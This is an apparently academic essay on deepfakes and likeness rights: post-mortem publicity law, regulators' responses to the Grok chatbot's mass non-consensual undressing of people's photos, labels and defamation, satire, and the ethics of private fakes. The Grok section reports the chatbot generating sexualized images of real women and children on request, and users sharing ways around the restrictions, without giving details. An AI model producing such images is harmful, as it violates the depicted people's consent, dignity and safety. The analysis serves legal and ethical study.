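The ownership account has its clearest advantage after death, because heirs can inherit property. California protects a commercially valuable likeness for 70 years after death. The heirs of the actor in picture F could use that law to stop the advertisement even if it was flattering. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, arranged to keep his likeness out of advertisements for 25 years after his death.

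The result depends heavily on where the person lived. Marilyn Monroe's estate lost a claim to her publicity rights in 2012 because its representatives had earlier said, for tax purposes, that she had lived in New York. That state did not recognize publicity rights for the dead when she died in 1962. In India, the Delhi High Court held in 2023 that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's privacy and publicity rights ended when he died, so his father could not use them against a film about him. In Germany, relatives can stop degrading attacks on a dead person's dignity, and in 1999 the Federal Court of Justice also let Marlene Dietrich's daughter claim damages for commercial uses of her mother's image.

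The Danish draft would protect everyone for 50 years after death. Its reasons are that an imitation may offend surviving relatives and that fakes of dead people can spread misinformation. Neither reason is about preserving an asset. The provision on performers expressly applies the Copyright Act's inheritance rules, but the provision on ordinary people's faces does not, even though after death the person whose consent it requires can no longer give it.

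Inheritance can also pressure a family to use the likeness. In Tennessee the right lasts ten years after death and then continues only while someone exploits it commercially, so relatives who want no advertisements at all may lose the power to prevent them. Tax can have a similar effect, because heirs who owe tax on a likeness may have to license it to pay the bill. The US tax authorities argued that Michael Jackson's image and likeness were worth about 161 million dollars when he died, and in 2021 a court valued them at roughly 4 million.

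Anita Allen and Rothman propose a different basis in *Postmortem Privacy* (2024). They dispute the common claim that privacy rights end at death, and argue that living people have an interest in what happens to them afterwards and that those who mourn them have separate interests. American law already recognizes some of these interests. In 2004 the Supreme Court let the family of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer who had killed himself, block the release of photographs of his body.

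The two approaches give different answers if the heirs sell the actor's face to the advertiser. Suppose the actor had refused every advertisement for 40 years but left no written instructions. If his face is ordinary property, it now belongs to the heirs, and they wrong nobody by selling it. But they may wrong him if his wishes still count.

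## How did governments describe the harm when Grok undressed people?

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that they could use the AI chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned X, had just added image editing to Grok there. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with a request to Grok such as "remove her clothes", and Grok's account would publicly post the altered picture in the same thread. Within a few weeks, governments with very different legal traditions had to say what was wrong with the same pictures, so their statements allow a rough comparison of the four accounts.

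### The pictures and the restrictions

The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualized. That scales up to about 3 million images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of these showed children. That figure is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could have moved it by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats it as a minimum and calls all of these pictures child sexual abuse material,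 but a sample of this kind can't establish that much.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Neither estimate shows how many people the pictures wronged. The Center did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and some adult performers had asked Grok to alter their own photographs. The Center also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, so many of the 3 million pictures contained no nudity.

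On January 9, 2026, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. The Record reported a few days later that the flow of pictures had slowed but not stopped, and the British prime minister's office complained that X had made creating unlawful images a premium service. On January 14, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to stop Grok from undressing people in jurisdictions where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A woman's protection therefore depended partly on the law where the user was.

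The separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) still found sexualized edits on X in March. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users were also openly sharing instructions for getting around the restrictions. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros in its stock market listing documents.

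### Indonesia, Malaysia and India: decency laws, dignity language

On January 7 Alexander Sabar, a senior official in Indonesia's communications ministry, said that altering people's photographs without consent potentially violated their rights to privacy and to their own image. According to the state news agency ANTARA, the ministry considered this more than a moral concern. It described a loss of control over one's "visual identity", which could cause psychological, social and reputational harm. The ministry was referring to the depicted person's own reputation and did not mention the family.

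Sabar cited Indonesia's new Criminal Code, which had come into force five days earlier. Article 172 defines pornography as material containing obscenity or sexual exploitation that violates moral norms, and Article 407 sets a prison term of six months to ten years. The definition does not depend on whether the woman agreed to the picture, although her consent was central to Sabar's complaint.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity, and citizens' security" (ANTARA, 2026). The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that lets it cut off platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content, and it summoned X to explain its safeguards. *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (OECD, 2026) records a warning that the ban could become permanent. One member of parliament had urged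 a block on more traditional grounds, saying irresponsible use of AI would damage "the nation's morals" (VOI, *Commission I of the DPR encourages Komdigi to block Grok AI*).

Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access a day later. It called the pictures obscene, indecent and grossly offensive, which are decency terms from the country's 1998 communications act, and it also called them non-consensual. The regulator had already written to X and xAI twice that month. Its demand concerned the tool's design, and it objected that the companies' answers relied on users to report pictures when the risk came from how the tool worked.

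India's information technology ministry sent X a formal letter about Grok on January 2, before Malaysia and Indonesia moved to ban it. Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, nevertheless calls those two countries the first to take action against Grok. The Indian ministry complained of obscene and indecent content, and also wrote of the dignity, privacy and safety of women and children. It wanted X to remove unlawful pictures, act against the users responsible and review how Grok handled requests, and it gave the company 72 hours to report what it had done. It warned that X could otherwise lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. X reportedly blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

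### Europe and California: safety, data and consent

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) lists the duties it is examining under the Online Safety Act 2023. X has to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, take steps to prevent them from seeing it, and remove it swiftly. Illegal content under the act includes intimate images shared without consent. Privacy appears once in the list, as something X must "have regard to". The investigation is therefore mainly about whether X had adequate systems, and Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to remove.

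On February 3 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began its own investigation and described the same pictures in terms of personal data. ICO (2026) says that when safeguards fail, people "lose control of their personal data" in ways that expose them to serious harm. Its Irish counterpart supervises X for the whole EU because X's European company is in Ireland. On February 17 that regulator announced that it would examine whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, had built protection into the design and had assessed the risks beforehand (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

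The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that arise from how the service works. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the basis. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists risks that include illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, used stronger words, calling sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation" in *EU launches probe into Grok AI feature creating deepfakes of women, minors* (Trinidad Tribune).

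California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on January 14 and two days later ordered the company to stop making and distributing the pictures. He relied on state laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices. Bonta emphasized that the people shown had not consented and that others were using the pictures to harass them.

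| Authority | Legal basis | Interest named | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, communications ministry | 2020 regulation on online services; Criminal Code articles on pornography | Dignity, privacy, control of one's image, security | Block until X showed adequate safeguards |
| Malaysia, communications regulator | Communications act of 1998 | Decency, consent | Block until X and xAI added safeguards |
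| India, information technology ministry | Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules | Decency, dignity, privacy, safety | Removal, a review of Grok, a report within 72 hours |
| UK, Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Safety from illegal content; child protection | Changes to X's systems; fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK, Information Commissioner's Office | UK data protection law | Control of personal data | Orders to comply; fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
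| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Safety, including from gender-based violence | Risk assessment and mitigation; fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Ireland, Data Protection Commission | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Lawful use of personal data | Compliance; fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California, attorney general | Laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair competition | Consent, freedom from harassment | Immediate halt |

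### Powers and beliefs

The descriptions in the second column reflect the powers each regulator has, so they shouldn't be read as national theories about the wrong. The ICO, for example, talks about data because data protection is its job. Two British regulators that say they are working closely together describe the same pictures differently, one as illegal content and the other as a loss of control over data. They differ because they have different jobs, not because Britain has two rival moral views. The same explanation applies to the difference between the Commission and the Irish authority.

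Officials reveal more about how they understand the harm when they say more than their statute requires. Sabar mentioned self-image when enforcing a pornography law, and Virkkunen mentioned degradation when enforcing a law about risk assessments, though neither law required it. Both the Indonesian and European descriptions are close to the dignity account. French officials called the pictures "sexual and sexist", as Mahr notes, which is closer to the feminist argument about subordination. None of the authorities in the table treated the wrong as a taking of property, even though Grok was using people's photographs without permission on a service that X had begun to charge for.

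These statements are still limited evidence, because officials wrote them for the press during a scandal and nearly all condemned pictures of women and of children together. Sexual pictures of children are illegal almost everywhere, whichever account of the wrong a country prefers, so it is hard to know how strongly the same officials would have reacted if Grok had put only adults in bikinis.

### Users, the platform and the model maker

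The choice of law affected who had to answer for the pictures. The Online Safety Act mostly regulates what users share with one another or find through search. It covered Grok's posts on X, but Ofcom (2026) said on February 3 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A chatbot that makes a picture for one user, without searching the web or sharing the result, is largely outside the act unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the act requires only age checks.

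The data protection cases have no such gap, because making a picture from someone's photograph already involves using their data. The ICO is investigating both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it. Treating the harm as a data protection matter therefore gave regulators the most direct route to the company that built the model. The Irish inquiry names only X but covers the creation of images as well as their publication. The law firm Macfarlanes considers the ICO's case arguably the more straightforward, because its legal questions are not new.

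Indonesia's ministry warned that users, as well as providers, could face criminal penalties. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and on February 6 it also became a crime to create one or ask someone else to create one.

Much of the Commission's case depends on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, although X had built it into the service. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok, whether as part of X or as a related system. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by assigning it to another company in the same group.

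People who sue can avoid this question by focusing on the product. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January after users had Grok make sexualized pictures of her. Her lawyers argued, among other things, that Grok was defectively designed. Under this claim, she is somewhat like a person injured by a car with bad brakes, and a court doesn't have to decide whether she lost honor, privacy or dignity. Plaintiffs in later suits allege that xAI lacked the guardrails usual in the industry and trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle. These accusations are untested.

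France has used criminal law. Police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value. Pursuing that suspicion would address an injury to investors, not to the women in the pictures.

### Did pictures without nudity count?

Many users asked Grok to put people in bikinis, so whether the law covered swimwear mattered for a large share of the pictures. California's deepfake law applies to images that show someone nude or engaged in sexual conduct, which leaves out most swimwear edits of adults. English law also treats images of breasts, genitals or buttocks covered only by underwear as intimate, but an ordinary bikini fits that definition less easily.

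The Irish authority wrote of "intimate and/or sexualised images", but data protection law covers images of a recognizable woman whether she is shown in a bikini or a raincoat. This breadth helps her bring a complaint. It doesn't provide a reason why the bikini image is worse, so a regulator has to find that reason elsewhere when it sets a fine.

Decency laws are broad in a different way, because indecency depends on the picture and not on the consent of the person shown. Malaysia's regulator could call a bikini edit indecent without measuring how much skin it exposed, but an official could also apply the word to a swimsuit photograph that a woman had posted of herself. The regulator also complained that the images were non-consensual, but this avoids the problem only if the legal outcome depends on consent.

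### Three days or eleven months

Indonesia went from a public warning to a block in three days, but the main cases in Britain and the EU are still open. Ofcom tested X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. On October 14 it narrowed the case to X's duties about illegal content and the related complaints procedures (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It set aside the duties about children's access to pornography after X fixed an age-check fault that had little to do with Grok. It had not yet issued even a provisional decision. The European Commission's case was also undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle described heavy US government pressure on Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

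How officials described the harm probably explains little of this difference. Hafid and Virkkunen described the wrong in similar terms, but Indonesian law let the ministry cut off access before making inquiries. Ofcom must set out its evidence and hear X's reply before it can find a breach. Only a court can order British internet providers to block a site, and Ofcom said it would not seek such orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

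Blocking was fast, but it cut off people who used Grok for translation or homework. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia did so conditionally on February 1, after X promised further safeguards. X announced its main restrictions four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its case, while several other governments were threatening action. The timing suggests that pressure worked, but it doesn't establish whose pressure mattered most.

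The EU has since banned "nudification" systems under the AI Act, and the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. It covers systems built to make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The second category could apply to a general chatbot such as Grok. Michael McNamara, one of the law's negotiators, also used the language of dignity to support this product safety rule. He said the apps have the purpose of "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

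Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. A study of other websites gives a reason to want both a ban and enforcement. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, but found manipulated pictures online for only eight. The strongest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms, and most of the sites in the study are small and often based abroad. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, though Britain now has a 48-hour limit like the one in the Take It Down Act. But a deadline would not have helped with one of the study's more common findings. For 22 members, a site showed a biography or official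 portrait beside a link to an app that would undress them, and such a page may contain no sexual picture to remove.

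## Does the wrong remain when everyone knows the picture is fake?

Anyone who saw one of Grok's pictures in its original thread could tell it was fake, because the request to undress the woman appeared just above it. In this respect the pictures were more like picture B, the labeled sexual scene, than picture A, which the man passes off as a real photograph. Governments still condemned Grok's pictures. A label on picture A would remove the lie, but any other wrong would remain. A label should help more with picture E, the fabricated bribe, because it harms the candidate mainly if voters believe it.

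### How a label defeats a defamation claim

*Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* applies the four elements of an American defamation claim to sexual deepfakes. First, the defendant must have made a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff. Second, the defendant must have communicated it to someone else without a legal privilege, such as the one for testimony in court. Third, the defendant must have been at least negligent about whether it was true. Fourth, either the law presumes harm from statements of that kind or the plaintiff has to prove a financial loss. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower someone's reputation in the community, and it is enough that a "substantial and respectable minority" would think less of the person.

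Picture A meets all four requirements. Courts accept that a picture can count as a statement, and in 2004 Iowa's Supreme Court upheld a finding of libel over a photograph altered to show a woman exposing her breasts. Viewers of picture A would wrongly conclude that the woman had sex in front of a camera. The man knows this is false because he made it up, and many courts presume harm from false claims about sexual conduct. The candidate in picture E also has a good claim. As a public figure, he must prove that the maker knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but anyone who invents a bribe knows it didn't happen.

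The label on picture B defeats the first element. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), a man sued over a doctored photograph that showed him making an obscene gesture. The Florida court agreed that the photograph alone would have suggested he had posed for it, but he lost because a caption indicated that it was doctored. An absurd scene can have the same effect as a caption, as in the minister Jerry Falwell's suit over *Hustler*'s parody of him.

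English law is similar. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), which Keren-Paz discusses, a newspaper printed images from a pornographic computer game whose makers had put two soap opera actors' faces on other people's bodies. The text criticized the makers and described the actors as victims. The actors argued that some readers would look only at the pictures, but the House of Lords held that a court must consider the publication as a whole. That rule is easier to defend for a newspaper than for a social media feed, where many people glance at a picture and never open the text.

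A label can also get lost. If a friend of the man reposts picture B without its label, the friend presents a fake as fact and may be liable for defamation. The woman's claim against the man himself is less certain, because he labeled the picture as fake when he posted it.

The result is harshest when labeling a picture as fake defeats a defamation claim but doesn't prevent the loss. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* points out that employers may avoid a job applicant who appears in sexual pictures online even if they learn that the pictures are fake. The woman in picture B could be turned down for a job this way and have no defamation claim, because the man truthfully told everyone that the picture was fake.

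### What the label leaves in place

On the honor account, the woman in picture B can still lose standing, because people may shun her over a picture they know is fake. An obviously fake picture of a candidate taking a bribe is less likely to harm the candidate's standing, because a community has little reason to think less of someone who took no money.

On the dignity account, picture B is almost as wrong as picture A. The man still used the woman in a sexual scene against her will, and the label amounts to an admission that he did. The candidate has a weaker complaint about a labeled picture E. He didn't agree to appear in the joke, but people who criticize a politician don't treat him as having less worth than others. The privacy account leads to a similar result, because only the sexual scene exposes anything intimate.

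Ownership gives the broadest protection against labeled fakes. If the candidate owns his face, labeled picture E uses it without permission, just as an unlabeled one would. The same reasoning would apply to most realistic political parody, so NO FAKES and Denmark's bill need exceptions for it.

Labels also do little about harassment. Mohlin (2025) describes how Patrick Carey, a 20-year-old in New York, put the faces of former classmates onto pornographic videos. He posted the videos with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers and encouraged strangers to contact them. A stranger who knew that a video was fake could still have called the number.

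### Rothman's two questions

In *Reframing Deepfakes*, an essay in a Columbia law journal's symposium issue, *Deepfakes*, Rothman (2026) proposes sorting fakes by whether the depicted person authorized them and whether they deceive the public into thinking they are authentic recordings. She defines a deepfake as something that appears to be an authentic recording of a person but isn't, whether or not it fools anyone, so her definition can include picture B.

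She identifies four kinds of deepfake:

- **Unauthorized.** The depicted person never agreed. Pictures A, B and E all belong here, as does an advertisement for a dental plan that used an AI version of Tom Hanks.
- **Authorized.** The depicted person agreed to this use. In a 2024 music video, the rapper Eminem dances with a digital replica of his younger self.
- **Deceptively authorized.** Someone has legal permission, but the depicted person never knowingly approved this particular use. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors allege that a company told them it wanted recordings only for research and then sold access to clones of their voices.
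- **Fictional.** The person doesn't exist. One example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-made "actress".

The two questions concern different victims. An unauthorized fake can humiliate the depicted person even if nobody believes it, though Rothman accepts that the amount of harm may differ. A deceptive fake can harm the public even with the depicted person's approval, as when a candidate misleads voters by commissioning a realistic fake video of himself rescuing flood victims.

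The third category extends Rothman's earlier warning about people who sign away control of their faces. She objects to bills that let someone other than the depicted person approve new uses.

The scheme is less helpful for comparing picture B with a labeled picture E, because both are unauthorized and neither deceives anyone. Rothman would allow some fakes of this kind, including political commentary and stories based on history. That would probably protect the labeled bribe but not the sexual scene. The difference depends on what the pictures show and why someone made them, which her two questions don't cover. She criticizes lawmakers for writing separate rules for elections, pornography and performers, but some of those distinctions still seem necessary.

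### Laws that require deception and laws that don't

American statutes differ on deception. A 2025 Pennsylvania criminal law covers a "forged digital likeness" only if it is likely to convince a reasonable person that it is genuine, so a clear label on picture B would give the man a good defense. A Texas statute on sexual deepfakes, which Rothman cites, defined them by their maker's intent to deceive. Rothman suggests that lawmakers add such requirements partly because they fear courts would otherwise strike down the laws on free-speech grounds.

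California's civil law on intimate images takes the opposite approach. The woman in picture B can sue even though nobody was fooled, and the statute expressly rules out a disclaimer as a defense. Liability under Tennessee's ELVIS Act also depends on permission, not deception. New York used to restrict digital replicas of dead performers only if they were likely to deceive the public, but it removed that condition in December 2025. A label there would no longer be enough to excuse a replica like the one in picture F.

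The federal Take It Down Act is harder to interpret. It covers an AI-made intimate picture if a reasonable person who viewed it "as a whole" could not distinguish it from an authentic one. A prosecutor could say that the test is about how real the body and face look. A defendant whose picture had "made by AI" written across the bottom could reply that the label is part of the whole picture. The version of the DEFIANCE Act that the US Senate passed in 2024, which would let victims sue, avoided this argument by covering such pictures whether or not a label says they are fake.

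Sobel thinks this confusion comes from the vocabulary of the statutes. Legislators write about forgeries and false images, but most of their laws also cover pictures that a reasonable viewer knows are invented. He borrows a distinction, described in Jotwell, from semiotics, the study of signs. A photograph is an "index" because the event it shows helped produce it, while a drawing is an "icon" because it only resembles its subject. A deepfake looks like an index but is an icon. A ban on labeled deepfakes is therefore more like a ban on offensive drawings than a ban on stolen photographs.

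That resemblance makes the bans harder to defend in court. The Supreme Court has struck down bans on burning the flag, and the Constitution generally protects written sexual fantasies about real people, however disturbing. Kugler and Pace argue that courts should instead treat sexual deepfakes like genuine intimate images published without consent, since several state supreme courts have upheld bans on publishing those. Their argument relies on how harmful people think the pictures are. Sobel's comparison with drawings is more accurate, but it would make a law protecting the woman in picture B easier to challenge.

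### What labels change

Kugler and Pace tested whether labeling a deepfake as fictional changes how people judge it. In their main study, a representative sample of American adults judged sexual and non-sexual videos made without the depicted person's consent, with or without such a label. People considered the sexual videos extremely harmful, and the label did not make them seem less wrong. It did make the non-sexual videos seem substantially less wrong. People were also more lenient toward non-sexual videos that did not show inherently discreditable conduct, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, people wanted makers of deepfakes to face both civil and criminal liability.

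These results suggest that most people don't apply one account to every fake. They judged non-sexual fakes much as defamation law does, by whether the video was likely to mislead and whether it showed something discreditable. For sexual fakes they seem to have considered another interest, which could be privacy, dignity or honor, but the study can't show which. It's also possible that respondents rated the unlabeled sexual videos so close to the top of the scale that a small improvement from the label didn't register.

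In a more recent preregistered experiment, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) studied blame and harm with 1,925 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia. They varied the race and gender of the person in a sexual deepfake, but not whether it carried a label, so their experiment doesn't test the earlier result.

In survey experiments with American adults, the political scientist Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on AI-made images made people less inclined to believe the posts that contained them. But knowing that something is fake doesn't always cancel its influence. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even if they had read and believed a warning that the video was fake. This is a serious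 problem for the candidate in picture E, because some voters may remember the bribe better than the label.

Keren-Paz cites older experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and others that found a similar effect with words. People who read that "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" thought roughly as badly of Jeanie as people who read that she did. Denials of a specific act, such as robbing a gas station, generally did more damage than abstract ones. A label on a fake picture resembles a very specific denial, because viewers can see the denied scene in detail. The comparison is imperfect, because readers may wonder why anyone would deny that Jeanie slapped her brother, while a label on an AI-made picture has an ordinary explanation.

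None of these experiments measures what a label does for the person in the picture. Rana Ayyub knew without a label that the video of her was fake, and it still made her ill. Most people evidently don't regard a label as a substitute for permission. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* reports that 84% of respondents wanted platforms to label AI-made content clearly, and 81% wanted platforms to have to remove unauthorized deepfakes, as they remove copyrighted music.

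### Satire and the First Amendment

A strong rule against known fakes could also prohibit satire, which often depends on the audience knowing that a scene is invented. The jury in Falwell's case rejected his defamation claim but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In 1988 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It reasoned that political cartoonists often mean to wound, and that jurors deciding whether a parody was "outrageous" would apply their own tastes. A public figure in Falwell's position therefore has to prove a false statement of fact.

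The ruling doesn't settle the case of picture B. The woman, unlike Falwell, is a private person, and *Hustler* printed a mock interview beside an ordinary photograph of him, with no picture of the sexual act. Sobel's analysis raises the question of why a labeled picture should have less protection than words describing the same scene. One plausible answer is that a reader has to imagine the scene, whereas the picture displays a recognizable woman to anyone who wants to look. This reason concerns exposure and sexual use, so it applies whether or not the viewer is deceived.

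A more recent case concerned the kind of fake in picture E. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. California then passed a law against materially deceptive content about candidates near an election. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls sued, and a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law that October, noting that on Kohls's video such a disclaimer would fill the whole screen.

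Mendez struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Rothman notes that Mendez objected partly because the law left out much of the problem it was supposed to address and discriminated between viewpoints. It covered fakes likely to hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. The ruling shows that under American law a state may violate a satirist's rights by requiring a label, even though a satirist who adds one voluntarily gains a good defense to defamation. The candidate in picture E could still sue for defamation, though a judgment might come long after the election.

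### Sexual pictures of politicians

Calling a picture a joke doesn't make it political satire. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes how Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Those who admitted making or sharing sexual deepfakes without consent often described them as jokes. If joking were a complete defense, the man who made picture B could use it too.

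*Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026) proposes distinguishing satire from coercion. European human rights law strongly protects satire of public figures, including some sexual satire, but someone who uses a fabricated sexual picture to extort money or silence is not contributing to a debate. The distinction works well for blackmail but is less clear when nobody makes a demand. The article's main example is Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislature, whose face appeared in a pornographic deepfake shared during an election campaign. Such a video can discourage women from standing for office even if the people who share it demand nothing. But a court that counted every discouraging picture as coercion could also ban harsh cartoons.

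Keren-Paz instead considers whether the sexual content is relevant to something the politician has said or done. He discusses a 2015 leaflet for a rock concert in Israel that showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing a swastika-like armband. He calls the armband vile but fair, since the artist could honestly have thought her politics were fascist. He considers the undressing unfair because nothing in her record made her sexuality relevant, and because people use this kind of ridicule mostly against women. But he thinks a naked picture of Donald Trump could be fair comment on Trump's sexual conduct.

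This argument identifies a real injury to equal participation in politics, and some evidence suggests that obvious satire can do damage. Keren-Paz cites a study in which people thought worse of someone after watching satire than after watching direct criticism. But satirists rely on exaggeration and far-fetched comparisons, and a judge who decides which insults are relevant has considerable power over political speech. The dignity account carries the same risk, as Germany showed when it convicted the cartoonist who drew Franz Josef Strauß as a pig. Honor laws carry a greater risk, because officials with the most standing to lose could make the largest claims.

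A narrower rule could prohibit realistic sexual pictures of real people and leave cartoons alone. An artist could still mock Shaked's politics by drawing her in almost any situation, but couldn't make what looks like a nude photograph of her. The rule would prevent some legitimate satire, since realism can be part of the joke. California's law on intimate images allows for this by exempting material of political or newsworthy value. Under the statute, a picture isn't newsworthy merely because it shows a public figure.

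## Is it wrong to make a picture that nobody else sees?

When an image model finishes a picture of a real woman, nobody has posted it yet. The man who requested it may keep the file for years or post it within a minute, and the model can't determine which. If making a picture that nobody else sees is harmless in itself, an AI company that refuses the request is only preventing a possible later wrong, much as a shop might refuse to sell spray paint to a teenager. If making it already wrongs the woman, the company's product helps to commit a wrong before anyone else has seen the picture.

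### Wrongs that need an audience

Nobody else has seen Picture C, so it neither defames the woman nor affects her honor. Even in South Africa, where an insult claim doesn't require a third person, the victim must have felt insulted.

It is less clear whether the man violates the woman's privacy. A person can intrude on someone's privacy without showing anyone what he finds, but this man hasn't pried into anything real. Keren-Paz would make people liable for distributing, hosting or even viewing a convincing intimate fake, but he exempts someone who makes one for his own use. He sees a strong case for lifting the exemption if the woman finds out. The man's liability would then depend on luck, such as whether someone repairing his laptop tells her about the picture. Tort law often works this way. For example, a driver who runs a red light owes no damages unless he hits someone. But if the woman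 can sue only after she finds out, damages would compensate her more for learning about the picture than for the man's making it.

On the dignity account, a picture can wrong the person it shows even if nobody but its maker sees it. Kant's borrower wrongs the lender with a false promise even if the lender never discovers the lie, and the man in picture C uses the woman without her agreement whether or not she learns of it. The property account gives the same result, since crossing a field without permission is trespass even if the owner is on holiday.

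After the Grok scandal, Feldman (2026) argued for an ownership-based rule in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*. He wants Congress to ban using anyone's photograph to create a fake image intended to depict that person, and relies on an old common-law right to control one's likeness. The ban would cover picture C. Read literally, it would also cover a birthday card that puts a friend on the moon, so treating the sexual picture as worse requires a further reason.

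### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 Carl Öhman described a problem for anyone who condemns picture C. Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, but that there is normally nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about someone who hasn't consented either. Öhman then imagines a deepfake that the depicted person can never find out about and nobody can distribute, so it causes no distress or loss of reputation. Like the fantasy, it is then just an image that someone has formed from what he has seen of another person. It seems we must either excuse the deepfake or condemn the fantasy, and Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma.

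He rejects some quick ways of distinguishing a private deepfake from a daydream. An elaborate daydream isn't worse than a simple one, so the extra effort a deepfake may take doesn't make it worse, and an app now needs only a click. It is also hard to see why it matters morally that a deepfake is a material object if nobody can share it.

Öhman's own answer uses a method from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that we can answer a question properly only once we know its purpose. For example, whether a hospital that has become a school is still the same building depends on whether the person asking wants the address or a doctor. Öhman finds no moral difference between the deepfake and the fantasy if we consider only one man, one woman and one file. But he thinks this leaves out the most relevant facts, which are that men make most sexual deepfakes, women appear in nearly all of them,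 and the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects. He doesn't think fantasizing in general has this role, because both men and women do it, though the content of a particular fantasy may still be objectionable.

One of his comparisons is to a party at an American university, where a fraternity with only white members hired black students to pose as slaves. The students agreed and the fraternity paid them well. Considering only the contract would miss that the party still demeaned black people as a group.

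Öhman's answer, like other arguments from subordination, gives the woman in picture C only a share in a complaint that belongs to women generally. The man can also say that one more file makes no difference. Öhman partly accepts this, comparing the practice to a heap of sand that is still a heap after someone removes a grain. That doesn't necessarily excuse him, because people can have a duty not to add to pollution even if their own contribution is negligible.

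Drawing is a harder case for Öhman. He imagines a man who makes realistic pornographic drawings of women he has seen during the day, then destroys the drawings. Öhman says whether this is wrong depends on whether such drawings play a part in oppressing women, and as far as he knows, they don't. The man could therefore do wrong by making such pictures with an app but not by drawing them, and the difference would depend on what other men were doing.

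### Is a file different from a thought?

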